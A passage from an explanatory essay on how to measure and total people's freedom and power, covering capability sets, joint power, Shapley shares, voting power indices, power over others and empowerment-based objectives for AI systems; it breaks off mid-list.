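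The domination account also has a gap, because it explains what is bad about each prisoner's position without measuring how many of them could get out. With two exits instead of one, no single prisoner could trap the others, at least until somebody had left. Two prisoners could still do it together, but Schmidt counts a power as weak if people can exercise it only together and are unlikely to coordinate. A second exit should therefore remove much of the domination, even though at least eight of the ten prisoners would still be stuck.

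It also doesn't carry over directly to workers, as Schmidt acknowledges, because a worker who leaves her class doesn't usually trap the rest. For workers, he starts from Ian Carter's argument that moving up takes hard work and going without, which rules out many other things a worker could have done. She is also less likely to succeed than a rich person is to stay rich. Carter's argument therefore shows that each worker is less free as an individual, without mentioning the class. Schmidt adds that a worker trying to move up depends on admissions officers, scholarship foundations and employers, who may prefer people from the right background. These replies explain why workers are less free than their employers, but they don't answer Cohen's point about numbers, because they would still apply if every worker had a way out.

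### Chairs at a party and seats on a train

Economists faced the same difficulty when they tried to measure what people are able to do. Amartya Sen proposed judging a society by people's *capabilities* instead of their incomes. A *functioning* is something a person manages to do or be, such as getting to work or being well fed, and her capability is the set of functionings she could have achieved. Someone who stays in Poland because she likes it there has a larger capability than someone who stays because the United States refused her a visa.

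In 1987 Kaushik Basu pointed out that a person's set of options may depend on what other people choose. *Functionings and Capabilities* (Basu and López-Calva, 2002) restates his argument for two people who trade. Suppose Ruth has ten apples, Omar has ten loaves, and they exchange them one for one. In a textbook treatment, each can choose any mix of ten items, which gives 11 mixes, or 3.46 bits. But if Ruth takes six loaves and four apples, Omar can have only the other four loaves and six apples. Only 11 of the 121 pairs of mixes add up to the ten apples and ten loaves that exist. If nothing goes to waste, their joint power is therefore 3.46 bits, half the sum of their individual powers.

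The textbook sets are also easy to inflate. One could offer Omar any number of mixes that he likes less than the one he already takes. He would ignore them and the trade would go ahead as before, but a society scored on the size of these sets would appear to have improved.

Basu and López-Calva think an option can still have value when not everyone can use it. They describe a party with a hundred guests and ten chairs, where most people prefer to stand and one chair stays empty all evening. They think each guest is free to sit. They then describe a railway carriage with ten seats and a hundred passengers with tickets, where one seat stays empty because everyone is too polite to grab it. People behave the same way in both places, but Basu and López-Calva think it would be wrong to say that every passenger is free to sit. The difference is that many passengers want the seat, while hardly any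 guests want the chair. A single passenger who set politeness aside would get the seat, but if all of them did, there would be a scramble, which would not happen at the party.

They note that the difficulty disappears in a game form, because what a person can try doesn't depend on what others choose. But counting attempts creates another problem, since a hundred passengers can all try to take a seat whether there is one seat or a hundred. For now, they suggest, people who compare societies may have to rely on what people have achieved, as the United Nations' Human Development Index does. That makes the numbers usable, but it gives the same score to someone who chose to stay in Poland and someone who couldn't get a visa.

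### Counting only what fits together

Several methods keep impossible combinations out of a total, and a second version of Cohen's room makes them easier to compare. In this version Ruth, one of the ten people in the room, controls the door and decides which one of them leaves, if anyone does. The other nine have no say.

| Method (bits) | Anyone can take the exit | Ruth decides who leaves |
|---|---|---|
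| Sum, others assumed to stay | 10 | 3.46 |
| Sum of options that everyone can use at once | 0 | 3.46 |
| Joint power | 3.46 | 3.46 |
| Power of a group of *k* people | log₂(*k* + 1) | 3.46 with Ruth, 0 without her |
| Equal-order shares of joint power | 0.35 each | 3.46 for Ruth, 0 for the rest |

One method is to count an option only if everyone could use it at once. In Cohen's room, that excludes the option to leave. Staying is then the only option counted for each person, so the total is zero, the same as in a room with no door. Nine exits for ten people would also score zero. In the other version of the room, nobody can get in Ruth's way, so her power counts in full. Someone who maximised this total would therefore reserve the door for her.

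The philosopher John Gray made a similar objection to Cohen. A telephone network can't carry everyone's calls at once, but nobody thinks this makes its subscribers unfree. Much of the difference is probably that callers who find the lines busy can try again later, and everyone may have made a call by the end of the day, whereas the door in Cohen's example never reopens.

An example of Carter's, which Schmidt quotes in his thesis, shows what else the rule leaves out. Ruth and Omar are in a room with ten places, each big enough for one person. If a wall divides the room equally, each can use five places. If they share the room, each can use nine places at any moment, because the other person occupies only one. Strict compossibility favours the wall, since neither can stand in a shared place while the other does. But they have 10 × 9 = 90 possible arrangements without the wall, compared with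 5 × 5 = 25 with it, so sharing raises their joint power from 4.64 to 6.49 bits.

One could relax the rule to require only that some proportion of people be able to use an option together, though someone would then have to choose the proportion. Steiner's approach would credit the exit to only one person, making the total 1 bit, but nothing about the room is a reason to choose one of the ten over the others.

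### Measuring the group as one

Joint power counts exactly the combinations that can happen. It also reflects differences that no formula based on individual powers could. The ten people who share one working door and each try to leave half the time have 0.06 bits each. So do ten people who each have their own door with a faulty lock that opens with the same probability of 0.20. Any total computed from individual powers is therefore the same for both groups. But the people sharing a door could agree who should use it, so their joint power is 3.46 bits. Agreement can't raise the other group's joint power above 0.56 bits.

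A drawback of joint power is that it stays the same no matter who holds it, as when the electrician moved control of a light from Ruth to Omar. It is 3.46 bits whether all ten people can reach the key or Ruth decides everything. It also assumes perfect coordination, but the ten people in the room may never agree on who should leave.

### Measuring every subgroup

In a footnote, Heitzig and Potham suggest keeping this information by measuring the power of every subgroup to attain goals it might have collectively, and basing the total on all of these figures instead of on individual powers alone. If we assume that everyone outside the subgroup stays put, any pair in Cohen's room has log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, whereas two people with separate exits would have 2 bits. The difference of 0.42 bits arises because the pair constrain each other. When Ruth controls the door, every subgroup that includes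 her has 3.46 bits and the rest have none, which identifies her as the one in charge.

But the number of subgroups grows fast, from 1,023 for ten people to about 8.6 billion for 33. Someone must also decide how to combine the subgroups' figures. Adding them gives about 2,589 bits for Cohen's room and 1,771 for the room that Ruth controls. This ranking may be right, but neither total measures anything the ten people can do.

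Schmidt's thesis contains an objection to giving groups this role. If all the people called Schmidt, Schmitt, Schmitz or Smith organised, they would be quite powerful, but that doesn't make Schmidt himself any freer. If we count only groups that are likely to act, their members' individual freedom already reflects what they can do together. This is a good reason not to give people credit for groups that will never form, but it is less convincing when a subgroup's figure reveals a limit. In Cohen's room, everyone has a full bit if we assume the others stay, and the limit appears only when we look at two people together.

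### Dividing joint power between people

The remaining method starts from joint power and divides it up. The chain rule for information also does this, but its shares depend on who comes first. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed averaging over every possible order. People join the group one at a time, and each gets credit for the power that the group gains when she joins. Her share, called the *Shapley value*, is her average credit over all the orders. The shares always add up to the joint power, so no power is counted twice, and they differ between the two rooms in the table.

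Calculating each person's share still requires a figure for every subgroup, which depends on what we assume everyone outside the subgroup does. Suppose Ruth and Omar have an exit that only one of them can use, and Ruth always gets it if both try because she stands nearer. Their joint power is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. If we measure each of them while the other stays put, each has 1 bit alone, and their shares are 0.79 bits each. If we measure each while the other goes for the door, Ruth still has 1 bit, but Omar has none. Her share becomes (1 + 1.58)/2 = 1.29 bits, and his becomes (0 + 0.58)/2 = 0.29 bits. Most of the disagreement is about which subgroup figures to use in the rule.

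A share also leaves out what kind of power a person has. Schmidt's thesis borrows an example from the philosopher Frank Hindriks, in which a group can carry a piano upstairs but nobody can do her part alone. Suppose the group is Ruth and Omar, and they also have a chair that either could carry up alone. For each object, they can jointly choose whether it goes upstairs, which is 1 bit, and the Shapley value gives each of them half a bit. But Ruth can take the chair up without Omar's help if he stays out of the way, whereas all she can do with the piano on her own is make sure it stays downstairs.

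## What do voting power indices show?

Voting is the best-studied case of people whose power depends on one another. A vote that must be unanimous needs everyone, so any one person can stop it, as with carrying the piano upstairs. Kaniovski's *Voting power as a probability when votes are not independent* describes voting power as depending on circumstances that other people create by casting their votes. Voting is also convenient to study because a constitution or a company's rules usually specify exactly how the votes combine.

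Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, trace the study of voting power back to Luther Martin, a delegate to the American Constitutional Convention of 1787, who feared that the large states would have too much power in Congress. Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist and psychiatrist, published the first proper measure of voting power in 1946, with the new United Nations in mind. Hardly anyone noticed it, and several people later reinvented it, starting with the American lawyer John Banzhaf in 1965. Shapley and Shubik (1954), in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*, had by then proposed a different index based on game theory.

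### Two ways to find the pivotal voter

A voter is *pivotal* if her vote decides the result, given how the others have voted. The *Penrose–Banzhaf measure* of her power is the probability that she is pivotal when everyone else votes by tossing a fair coin.

Suppose Ruth, Omar and Lena vote on a proposal by simple majority. Omar and Lena can vote in four equally likely ways: both yes, both no, or split in either of two ways. Ruth is pivotal only if they split, so her power is ½. If the proposal instead needs all three votes, she is pivotal only if both others vote yes, so her power is ¼.

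Penrose started from how often a voter gets the result she voted for. Under majority rule, Ruth does so three times in four. But someone whose vote never affected the result would still agree with it half the time, by luck. To remove the luck, Penrose doubled the probability and subtracted 1, which gives 2 × ¾ − 1 = ½ again. Felsenthal and Machover (2003) also express the measure in money in *A Priori Voting Power*. Suppose you will gain £1 million if the proposal passes and lose £1 million if it fails, and you know nothing about how anyone will vote. Controlling Ruth's vote would then be worth £500,000 to you under majority rule and £250,000 under unanimity.

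The *Shapley–Shubik index* is the Shapley value from the last section, where a group's power is 1 if it can pass a proposal by itself and 0 if it can't. Each voter's index is the share of joining orders in which she is pivotal, meaning that her vote is the one that gives the proposal enough support to pass. Three people can join in six orders. The second person to join is always pivotal under majority rule, and the third is always pivotal under unanimity. Ruth is second in two orders and third in two, so her index is ⅓ under either rule.

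### Totals from 0.75 to 3

| Rule for three voters | Penrose–Banzhaf power | Total | Shapley–Shubik index | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | ½ each | 1.5 | ⅓ each | 1 |
| Unanimity | ¼ each | 0.75 | ⅓ each | 1 |
| Ruth decides alone | 1 for Ruth, 0 for the others | 1 | 1 for Ruth, 0 for the others | 1 |
| Changing any one vote flips the result | 1 each | 3 | does not apply | |

The three voters' joint power is 1 bit under each of these rules, since together they can pass the proposal or reject it. The Penrose–Banzhaf total varies because more than one person can be pivotal in the same vote. *The pivotal set of a Boolean function* (2024) shows that the total equals the average number of pivotal voters. Under majority rule, three voters who each toss a coin all vote the same way a quarter of the time, and then nobody is pivotal. The rest of the time they split two to one, and both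 people on the winning side are pivotal, because either could have changed the result by switching. The average number of pivotal voters is therefore ¾ × 2 = 1.5.

This is the same double counting as with the lights, because Ruth's Penrose–Banzhaf power equals the information her vote carries when the other votes are known. The total can't be less than the information all the votes carry together. Under unanimity, that information is only 0.54 bits, because a proposal would pass one time in eight if coin tosses decided the votes, so a total of 0.75 is possible.

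The rule in the last row works like the corridor light with a switch for each person. Penrose's two definitions give different totals for it. Every voter is always pivotal, so the total is 3 by one definition. But Ruth gets the result she voted for only half the time, and doubling that and subtracting 1 gives her a power of 0. The same is true of the other voters, so the total is 0 by the other definition. Felsenthal and Machover exclude such rules by requiring that extra support can never defeat a proposal.

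Among the rules that remain, majority voting has the highest total. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) explains that, for these rules, the total is the average number of voters who agree with the result minus the average number who disagree. Majority voting always sides with the larger group, which makes that difference as large as possible.

When the number of voters n is large, the chance that the others split evenly, making a given voter pivotal, is about √(2/(πn)). Multiplying by n gives a total of about √(2n/π), which is 8 for 101 voters and 80 for 10,001. Most of the time, none of the 101 voters is pivotal. But about 16% of votes end 51 to 50, and then all 51 people on the winning side are pivotal at once. The total is as high as 8 mostly because each of these narrow results is counted 51 times, once for each pivotal voter.

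### Indices that always sum to 1

The Shapley–Shubik indices sum to 1 because each order has exactly one pivotal voter. *On Shapley Values and Threshold Intervals* (2025) gives another explanation, which shows how closely they are related to the Penrose–Banzhaf indices. If everyone votes yes with the same probability p, Ruth is pivotal with probability 2p(1 − p) under majority rule and p² under unanimity. Setting p to ½ gives the Penrose–Banzhaf figures of ½ and ¼. Averaging over all p from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley–Shubik figure, which is ⅓ under both rules.

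If each voter independently votes yes with probability p, the sum of the voters' chances of being pivotal equals the rate at which the proposal's chance of passing rises with p. That chance rises from 0 when everyone votes no to 1 when everyone votes yes, so the average rate is 1. The two measures therefore differ in what they assume about other people. Penrose and Banzhaf assume that each voter is equally likely to vote either way, while the Shapley–Shubik average allows for proposals that nearly everyone likes or dislikes. *Mapping Power Relations* (2025) reaches a similar result from a measure of bargaining power that is proportional to one index or the other, depending on how likely each combination of preferences is.

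The *normalised Banzhaf index* sums to 1 simply because it divides each voter's Penrose–Banzhaf power by the total. Banzhaf himself cared mainly about the ratio of one voter's power to another's, which this division preserves, but it distorts comparisons between two voting rules.

Suppose Ruth, Omar and Lena must all agree to pass a proposal, and Sam has no vote. Then Sam gets a vote, but a proposal still needs only three yes votes. Ruth is now pivotal if exactly two of the other three vote yes, so her power rises from ¼ to ⅜. Everyone else's power rises too, and the total doubles from 0.75 to 1.5. But Ruth's normalised index falls from ⅓ to ¼ because there are now four equal voters, so anyone who looked only at the index would wrongly conclude that Sam's vote had reduced her power.

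When Spain and Portugal joined the European Community in 1986, every existing member's chance of being pivotal in the Council of Ministers fell. Ireland's share of the power, which is what the normalised index measures, rose only because Ireland lost less than most of the others. Felsenthal and Machover admit that they once misused the normalised index themselves.

Shares are still useful for questions about equality. *Existence of Fair Resolute Voting Rules* (2026) studies two-candidate rules that give every voter the same influence, as measured by each index in turn. *Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games* (2026) considers summing the squares of the voters' Shapley–Shubik indices, much as economists measure market concentration. With three voters, the sum is 1 for a dictator and ⅓ for both majority rule and unanimity. This is a fair measure of how concentrated power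 is, but it doesn't show how much easier it is to pass something by majority than by unanimity.

### What happens when voters merge

In a five-person majority vote, Ruth is pivotal if the other four split two to two, which they do in 6 of 16 ways. Her power is therefore 0.375, and so is everyone else's. Suppose she and Omar agree to always vote together. Their votes decide the outcome unless the other three are unanimous, so the pair has a power of 6/8 = 0.75, the sum of their separate powers. If Lena joins them, the three always win and their power is 1, but their separate powers sum to 1.125, which is too large to be a probability.

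Felsenthal and Machover (2000), in *Annexations and Alliances*, note that adding individual powers gives the correct total for any two voters who merge, but not in general for three or more. To see why it works for two, suppose Ruth and Omar change from no to yes one after the other. If the pair is pivotal, exactly one of those changes flips the result. The first to change does so while the other is still voting no, and the second does so while the other is voting yes. Averaged over the two orders, each has a partner voting yes half the time, as if the partner had tossed a coin.

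The match breaks down with three people. Each person goes second in a third of the orders, and then has one partner at yes and one at no. Coin tosses would split her partners that way half the time. In the five-person vote, a person is most likely to be pivotal when her partners are split, so the coin-toss figures are too high.

A merged group's power also doesn't show whether its members gained by merging. A member influences the result by influencing how the bloc votes, so her power is her power inside the bloc multiplied by the bloc's power. If Ruth, Omar and Lena settle their common vote by majority, each has ½ × 1 = 0.5, up from 0.375, even though the bloc's power is less than the sum of their old powers. The other two voters now have no power, and the total for all five falls from 1.875 to 1.5.

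In the 1990s two political scientists, Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis, asked why Italy, Spain, Portugal and Greece would ever vote as a bloc in the European Union's Council of Ministers, since their combined normalised index would drop from 0.322 to 0.247. Felsenthal and Machover answered with the Penrose–Banzhaf measure, under which Italy, the strongest of the four, had a power of 0.113, and Portugal and Greece, the weakest, had 0.059 each. The bloc would have 0.356, and if a common position needed three of its four members, each would have 0.133, more than any of them had alone.

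Forming a bloc can also increase its members' combined power while leaving one of them with less. Felsenthal and Machover describe a council whose members have 6, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1 votes, with 11 needed to pass a proposal. If the largest member merges with two of the smallest, the bloc's power is 36/64, slightly more than the 35/64 the three had in total before. But the largest member had 33/64 alone, and would have at most 27/64 in the bloc if its partners had any real say in how the bloc votes.

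Gelman (2003), in *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma*, concludes that voting power "is not a constant-sum quantity". When nine people vote by majority, each has a power of 0.273. If three of them form a bloc, those three rise to 0.391 each and the other six fall to 0.156. If the six then form two blocs of their own, everyone has 0.25. Each step raises the power of the people who take it, but all nine end up with less than they started with. In a more extreme case, a lottery picks one of the nine to decide for everybody, which gives them equal power of only 0.111 each.

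### Influence and prizes

Felsenthal and Machover think that much of the confusion about totals comes from using the word "power" for two things. They distinguish I-power, a voter's *influence* over whether a proposal passes, from P-power, the share a voter can expect of a fixed *prize* that the winners divide. Penrose was measuring influence, while Shapley and Shubik were concerned with the division of a prize.

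The shares of a prize have a fixed total because there is only one prize to divide. James Coleman, an American sociologist who devised separate measures of the power to block and the power to initiate action, gave the example of a party convention. The winning candidate hands out jobs and favours to the delegations that backed him, so if one delegation can expect more, the others must expect less. But Coleman thought such cases were unusual. If a town votes to build a bridge, nobody has to divide it up, because even the people who voted against it can cross it.

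The distinction explains the two figures for Ruth under majority rule and unanimity. Three people in equal positions who are competing for a prize can each expect a third of it under either rule, but if they are deciding about a bridge, each has twice as much influence under majority rule as under unanimity. Normalising the influence figures makes them look like shares of a prize, which led Garrett and Tsebelis to treat a falling share as a loss. *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans* (2025) calculates both indices for a larger EU and distinguishes between the two meanings.

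The two ideas also assume that voters behave differently. People who care about the bridge can vote on its merits, in secret if they like, but those who want a share of a prize have to strike a bargain before the vote, and a secret ballot would prevent them from checking that everyone had kept to it. There is no generally accepted theory of how such bargains turn out among three or more people. Felsenthal and Machover therefore doubt that there can be a consistent measure of power in the sense of a prize, although they consider the Shapley–Shubik index the best attempt.

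The formula alone doesn't determine whether an index measures influence or a share of a prize. Philip Straffin showed in 1977 that the Shapley–Shubik index can also measure influence, if we assume that all voters share the same unknown probability of voting yes. Felsenthal and Machover object that this treats voters as clones. Even under that assumption, the indices sum to 1 because of how the averaging works. The total would be meaningful only if the voters were dividing something fixed, and here they have no prize to share.

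### Votes are not coin tosses

*The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power* (Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx, 2002) points out that voting power indices depend on a statistical model of how people vote. *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, 2004) tested the coin-toss model. If voters tossed coins, percentage margins would be proportional to the number of voters raised to the power −0.5, so a state with a hundred times as many voters would have margins a tenth as large. In American presidential elections from 1960 to 2000, the best-fitting exponent across the states was −0.16. Margins in congressional, state and European elections also shrank much less than the coin-toss model predicts.

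Gelman and colleagues then removed the national swings from the presidential results and randomly grouped the congressional districts into imaginary states. The best-fitting exponent became −0.494, almost exactly the −0.5 expected if voters tossed coins. Real margins stay wide in big electorates because news and local loyalties move many voters in the same direction.

When whole electorates swing together, a voter's chance of being pivotal is roughly proportional to 1/n, so the total across all n voters hardly grows as n increases. Suppose forecasters expect a party to get 51% of the vote, with a standard error of two percentage points. By Gelman and colleagues' formula, each voter's chance of being pivotal is about 17.6/n, so the total is about 17.6 for both ten thousand voters and a million. If each voter instead decided by coin toss, the totals would be about 80 and 798.

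It also affects how many votes countries should have in an international assembly. Penrose argued that a nation of 400 million people should have ten times as many votes as a nation of 4 million, because if people voted as if by tossing coins, each citizen of the larger nation would have a tenth as much influence over their own government's position as each citizen of the smaller one. If the fraction is closer to a hundredth, as the election data suggest, the larger nation should have nearly a hundred times as many votes.

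Felsenthal and Machover defend the measures as tools for judging rules, not for predicting votes. They compare equal voting power to equality before the law, which doesn't promise that everyone will do equally well in practice. They argue that people who design a constitution should ignore current alliances, since these will change, and that assuming every combination of votes is equally likely is one way to do so. Gelman and colleagues don't object to ignoring current alliances, but they argue that a model can treat all voters alike without treating all combinations of votes alike, and that a general model should fit patterns found in every electoral system they examined.

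The defence works well for some uses. From 1958 to 1972 Luxembourg had one vote in the Council of Ministers, the other five members had two or four votes each, and a proposal needed twelve. The other members' votes always added up to an even number, so Luxembourg's vote could never make the difference, and no election data could overturn that finding. Penrose's advice about large and small nations is much more open to challenge from such data, because it depends on how quickly close results become rare as the number of voters grows.

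Which of two rules gives more total power can depend on the assumption that people vote by coin toss. Suppose Ruth, Omar and Lena always agree, and favour half of all proposals. Under majority rule none of them is ever pivotal, because the other two never split, so total power is 0. Under unanimity each of them is pivotal whenever the other two vote yes, which is half the time, so the total is 1.5. With coin tosses, majority rule had twice the total of unanimity. The total of 0 is also a case of cancellation, since all three get the result they want every time.

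Kaniovski and Das (2015), in *Measuring voting power in games with correlated votes using Bahadur's parametrisation*, simulated every possible voting game with up to six players. They found that when votes are positively correlated, the Penrose–Banzhaf measure and the Shapley–Shubik index both tend to overstate people's chances of being pivotal, but the Shapley–Shubik index is usually closer to the true value. They would keep the Penrose–Banzhaf measure for designing constitutions and use the Shapley–Shubik index to study how power is distributed afterwards.

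*Standard Voting Power Indices Work*, whose title responds to Gelman and colleagues, reports an experiment in which people in supervised online chat rooms controlled blocks of votes and traded their support. Two standard indices reflected the power of the blocks, while other indices and the number of votes did not. The experiment supports using these two indices where people bargain over votes, but it doesn't address whether votes in large electorates behave like coin tosses.

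In companies and other bodies with one large member and many small ones, the large member's measured power depends heavily on the choice of index. Suppose one shareholder has 20 votes, 80 others have one vote each, and a motion needs 51. The large shareholder is pivotal if between 31 and 50 of the small ones vote yes. If the small shareholders vote by coin toss, their yes and no votes are usually nearly equal, and the large one is pivotal 97% of the time. If all the shareholders instead vote yes one after another in a random order, any number of small ones from 0 to 80 is equally likely to come before the large one, so it is pivotal in 20 of 81 cases, or about 25% of the time.

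*Power and Control in Complex Networks* (2026) describes the Shapley–Shubik index as a key tool for analysing corporate control. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) studies the Board of Governors of the International Monetary Fund and advises against using the index for such bodies. It cites the economist Dennis Leech's finding that the index tends to understate the influence of the largest member in real voting bodies. This finding makes sense if small shareholders rarely organise. If they began to vote together, the large shareholder would seldom be pivotal, even with the same 20 votes.

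## Should power over other people count?

Voters all try to influence the same decision. Power over another person is more direct, and using it can reduce what that person can do. Someone adding up individual powers could count this power, ignore it or subtract it.

### Two radios and two switches

Suppose Ruth and Omar are in separate rooms, each with a radio that gets four stations. Each also has a switch that locks the other's radio on the first station. If Omar never uses his switch, Ruth can pick any of her four stations, and she can lock his radio or leave it alone. That gives her 4 × 2 = 8 possible results, or 3 bits of power. Omar has the same power if Ruth never uses her switch, so their individual powers add up to 6 bits.

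If Omar always uses his switch, Ruth can't choose a station. She can still decide whether to lock his radio, which gives her 1 bit. If we assume the same about Ruth when we measure Omar, the total is 2 bits.

Now suppose we remove both switches. Each person can then only choose among four stations, so each has 2 bits and the total is 4. Removing the switches therefore lowers the total from 6 to 4 if we assume that people would have left them alone, and raises it from 2 to 4 if we assume that people would always have used them.

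Other assumptions give results in between. If Omar locks Ruth's radio with probability q, she can always get the first station, but she gets any other station she wants with probability 1 − q. Her goal-attainment power is

1 + log₂(1 + 3(1 − q)²)

where the first 1 is her choice about Omar's radio. If q is ½, she has 1.81 bits and the pair's total is 3.61. The break-even point is at about 42%. If people use their switches more often than that, removing them raises the total.

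The total of 6 bits double counts because it includes both Ruth's ability to lock Omar's radio and the stations Omar would lose if she did. Together they can produce 25 results: 16 with both radios free, 8 with one locked and 1 with both locked. Their joint power is therefore 4.64 bits.

### Four ways to count

The table gives the total for both people, in bits, under four rules about what counts.

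| What counts | Switches never used | Used half the time | Always used | Switches removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All power | 6 | 3.61 | 2 | 4 |
| Choices about one's own radio | 4 | 1.61 | 0 | 4 |
| Choices about one's own radio that nobody else can take away | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Choices about one's own radio, minus power over the other person | 2 | −0.39 | −2 | 4 |

Counting all power avoids having to decide which kinds of power are acceptable. But an AI system that maximised this total would install switches in every room if it predicted that people would rarely use them.

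If we count only what people can do with their own radios, removing the switches never lowers the total, and raises it if anyone would ever have used a switch. But it is hard to decide which choices are private. If the wall is thin and Ruth's radio drowns out Omar's, her choice of station also interferes with him.

The third rule is close to the philosopher Philip Pettit's view of freedom, which he called "anti-power" in 1996 and, as he recalls, renamed "non-domination" a year later. On this view, someone who can interfere with you arbitrarily dominates you even if they never interfere. Ruth can listen to the second, third and fourth stations only because Omar lets her, so none of these counts. That leaves her with the first station and 0 bits, the same as if we had assumed the worst about Omar.

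Pettit doesn't object to all power over other people. In one of his examples, you give a friend the key to your alcohol cupboard and tell them to return it only at a day's notice. If you ask for a drink tonight, your friend will refuse, but you are not dominated because the friend is following your instructions. The radios could work this way too if each person had a release button that undoes a lock on their own radio. Omar's switch would then work only as long as Ruth accepts the lock. Each person would have a secure 2 bits, plus another bit if the other person is willing to accept a lock, so the total would be between 4 and 6 bits. The total would still depend on what we assume about other people, but it couldn't fall below what Omar and Ruth would have without switches.

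A release button protects people better than consent given once. If Ruth signs a contract that lets Omar lock her radio for life, she has consented to his power, but she can't control it afterwards.

*Does a Mugger Dominate?* argues that Pettit's idea is ambiguous. On one reading it covers far too many people, and on the other it becomes a theory about interference again. Any passer-by could break into Ruth's room and jam her radio. If that possibility counts, she has 0 bits even after the electrician has removed the switches. If we ignore it because it is unlikely, the measure depends on probabilities again.

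Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer would accept that, since they hold that a master makes people less free by making interference likely. Pettit thinks someone with a master is unfree by definition, however kind the master is. The philosopher Jonah Goldwater defends the older view that freedom is the absence of interference. He argues that government regulation does interfere with people, but protection from greater interference can outweigh this. A law against the switches fits his description. It removes each person's choice to lock the other's radio, which is 1 bit, and protects the 2 bits each would lose if their own radio were locked.

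The fourth rule subtracts 1 bit for each person's choice about the other's radio. In every case, it favours removing the switches by 2 bits more than a rule that counts only private choices. But it also penalises the power to help. If all Ruth's switch could do was free Omar's radio when it jammed, the rule would still subtract a bit.

### Did abolition cost slaveholders freedom?

Libertarian writers have argued about the same question in the much more serious case of slavery. The philosopher Matt Zwolinski, in *Libertarianism and Liberty, Part 3*, says that abolition in the United States made slaveholders less free, because the law now stopped them from forcing people to work, restraining them and beating them. Zwolinski thinks it was right to take this freedom away, but insists that it was a freedom, since "freedom is one thing; justice is another". To find abolition's net effect on freedom,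 one would have to subtract the slaveholders' loss from the gain of the people they had enslaved, and he doubts that there is a unit for measuring both.

J. C. Lester, another libertarian philosopher, replies that slaveholders lost only licence, the power to restrict other people's liberty. They lost no liberty, and nobody restricted theirs in return. He also thinks that rough comparisons don't need a unit. One can tell that one object is more than twice as big as another without measuring either, and one can often tell which of two countries is freer from the direction of migration between them.

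Pettit's theory also implies that abolition needn't compromise anyone's freedom, as long as the law that frees people isn't itself an arbitrary power. Beaumont (2019), in *Mill and Pettit on Freedom, Domination, and Freedom-as-Domination*, explains that Pettit takes this to refute John Stuart Mill, who held that coercion can compromise someone's freedom of choice even when it doesn't dominate them.

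Zwolinski and Lester disagree mostly about the word "freedom". Both accept that slaveholders lost power, so anyone measuring power has to decide whether to count that loss.

Suppose Omar can set both his own radio and Ruth's to any of four stations, and Ruth can't control hers. He can produce 4 × 4 = 16 results, which gives him 4 bits of power, and Ruth has 0. If Ruth then gains control of her own radio, each has 2 bits, so the total is still 4. If Omar had controlled ten other people's radios, the total would be 22 bits both before and after they gained control of them. When a master controls everything that other people do, he gains all the power they lose, so a plain sum gives the disturbing answer that abolition leaves the total unchanged.

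If we count only what each person can do with their own radio, freeing Ruth raises the total from 2 bits to 4. Lester's distinction between liberty and licence gives a reason to count this way. A total that gives more weight to people with little power would also distinguish the two cases, but only because the master has more than his share. It would be the same whether two people each controlled the other's radio or their own, since each would have 2 bits either way.

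### Wishes about other people

Economists and philosophers had a similar argument about adding up people's preferences. John Harsanyi, an economist who defended utilitarianism, wanted to exclude antisocial preferences, such as those based on sadism, envy or malice. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin instead separated people's preferences about what they themselves will have from their preferences about what others will have, and argued that including the second kind counts some people twice. For example, if some people who don't swim want their town to build a swimming pool because they want swimmers to be happy, each swimmer benefits from their own preference and from somebody else's.

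Harsanyi's test is hard to apply to power because a game form doesn't include motives. Ruth might lock Omar's radio out of spite or because he has fallen asleep with it blaring, but her switch is the same in both cases. Dworkin's test depends on what a preference is about, so it can be applied to a list of possible results. It would exclude both "Omar's radio is locked" and "Omar's radio is free" from Ruth's list. Excluding the second seems acceptable because, if she frees his radio, the benefit is counted as part of his own power.

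Heitzig and Potham let whoever writes the list of goals decide whether power over other people counts. A goal can be any condition of the world, so "Omar's radio is locked" can be one of Ruth's goals. Her list doesn't have to include it, because the list only has to cover every possible state, and four goals about the station on her own radio do that.

In an appendix, they consider removing this choice by making every possible state a goal, so that each of Ruth's goals specifies what both radios are doing. Without switches there are 16 combinations, and if Omar chooses his station at random, she can attain each with probability ¼. The squares of these probabilities add up to 16 × 1/16 = 1, so she has 0 bits of power (counting only future outcomes). If she has a switch, she can also attain four more states for certain, one for each of her stations with Omar's radio locked. The sum rises to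 5, and her power to 2.32 bits.

Even if Omar always locks Ruth's radio, she has 0.32 bits of power, more than she would have if neither of them had a switch. Under this list of goals, removing both switches never raises the total, however often people use them. The measure treats Omar's free choice as a source of uncertainty, like a coin toss, so Ruth gains power by making him predictable.

Leaving other people out of the goals creates a different problem, because Heitzig and Potham also use the goals to predict behaviour. If nobody's list includes locking someone else's radio, Omar has no reason to use his switch in their model. An AI system might then conclude that the switch is harmless. It would probably be better to use a broad list to predict what people will do and a narrower one to decide which of their abilities count.

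They discuss whether their system would give people the means to harm others. They expect, without a formal analysis, that it rarely would, because it gives extra weight to people with little power. Suppose the system is deciding whether to give a switch to Ruth alone. With a plain sum, it would do so if it expected her to use the switch less than 42% of the time. Their formula lowers that threshold, but not to zero. If the system were sure that Ruth would never use the switch, it would count giving it to her as an improvement, because her power would rise and nobody else's would fall. They acknowledge that they did not study people's influence over one another's power, and that limitation is especially important here.

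### Transfer empowerment

Excluding or subtracting power over other people requires measuring it separately. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, do this with a version of transfer empowerment that measures how much information one agent's actions can carry into what another agent later senses. They propose three quantities for a robot to increase: the human's empowerment, the transfer empowerment from human to robot, and the robot's own empowerment. These roughly correspond to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, which told robots to keep humans safe, obey them and protect themselves. The proposal encourages one agent's power over another, since a robot that increases the second quantity stays where the human can affect it and responds predictably to the human.

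*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* uses the version from the example of Omar's threats, which measures influence on what the other agent does next. The difference matters for the radios. If Omar can see whether his radio is locked, Ruth has 1 bit of transfer empowerment over what he senses. Her influence over what he plays depends on what he would have played anyway:

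- If he would always choose the third station, she has 1 bit.
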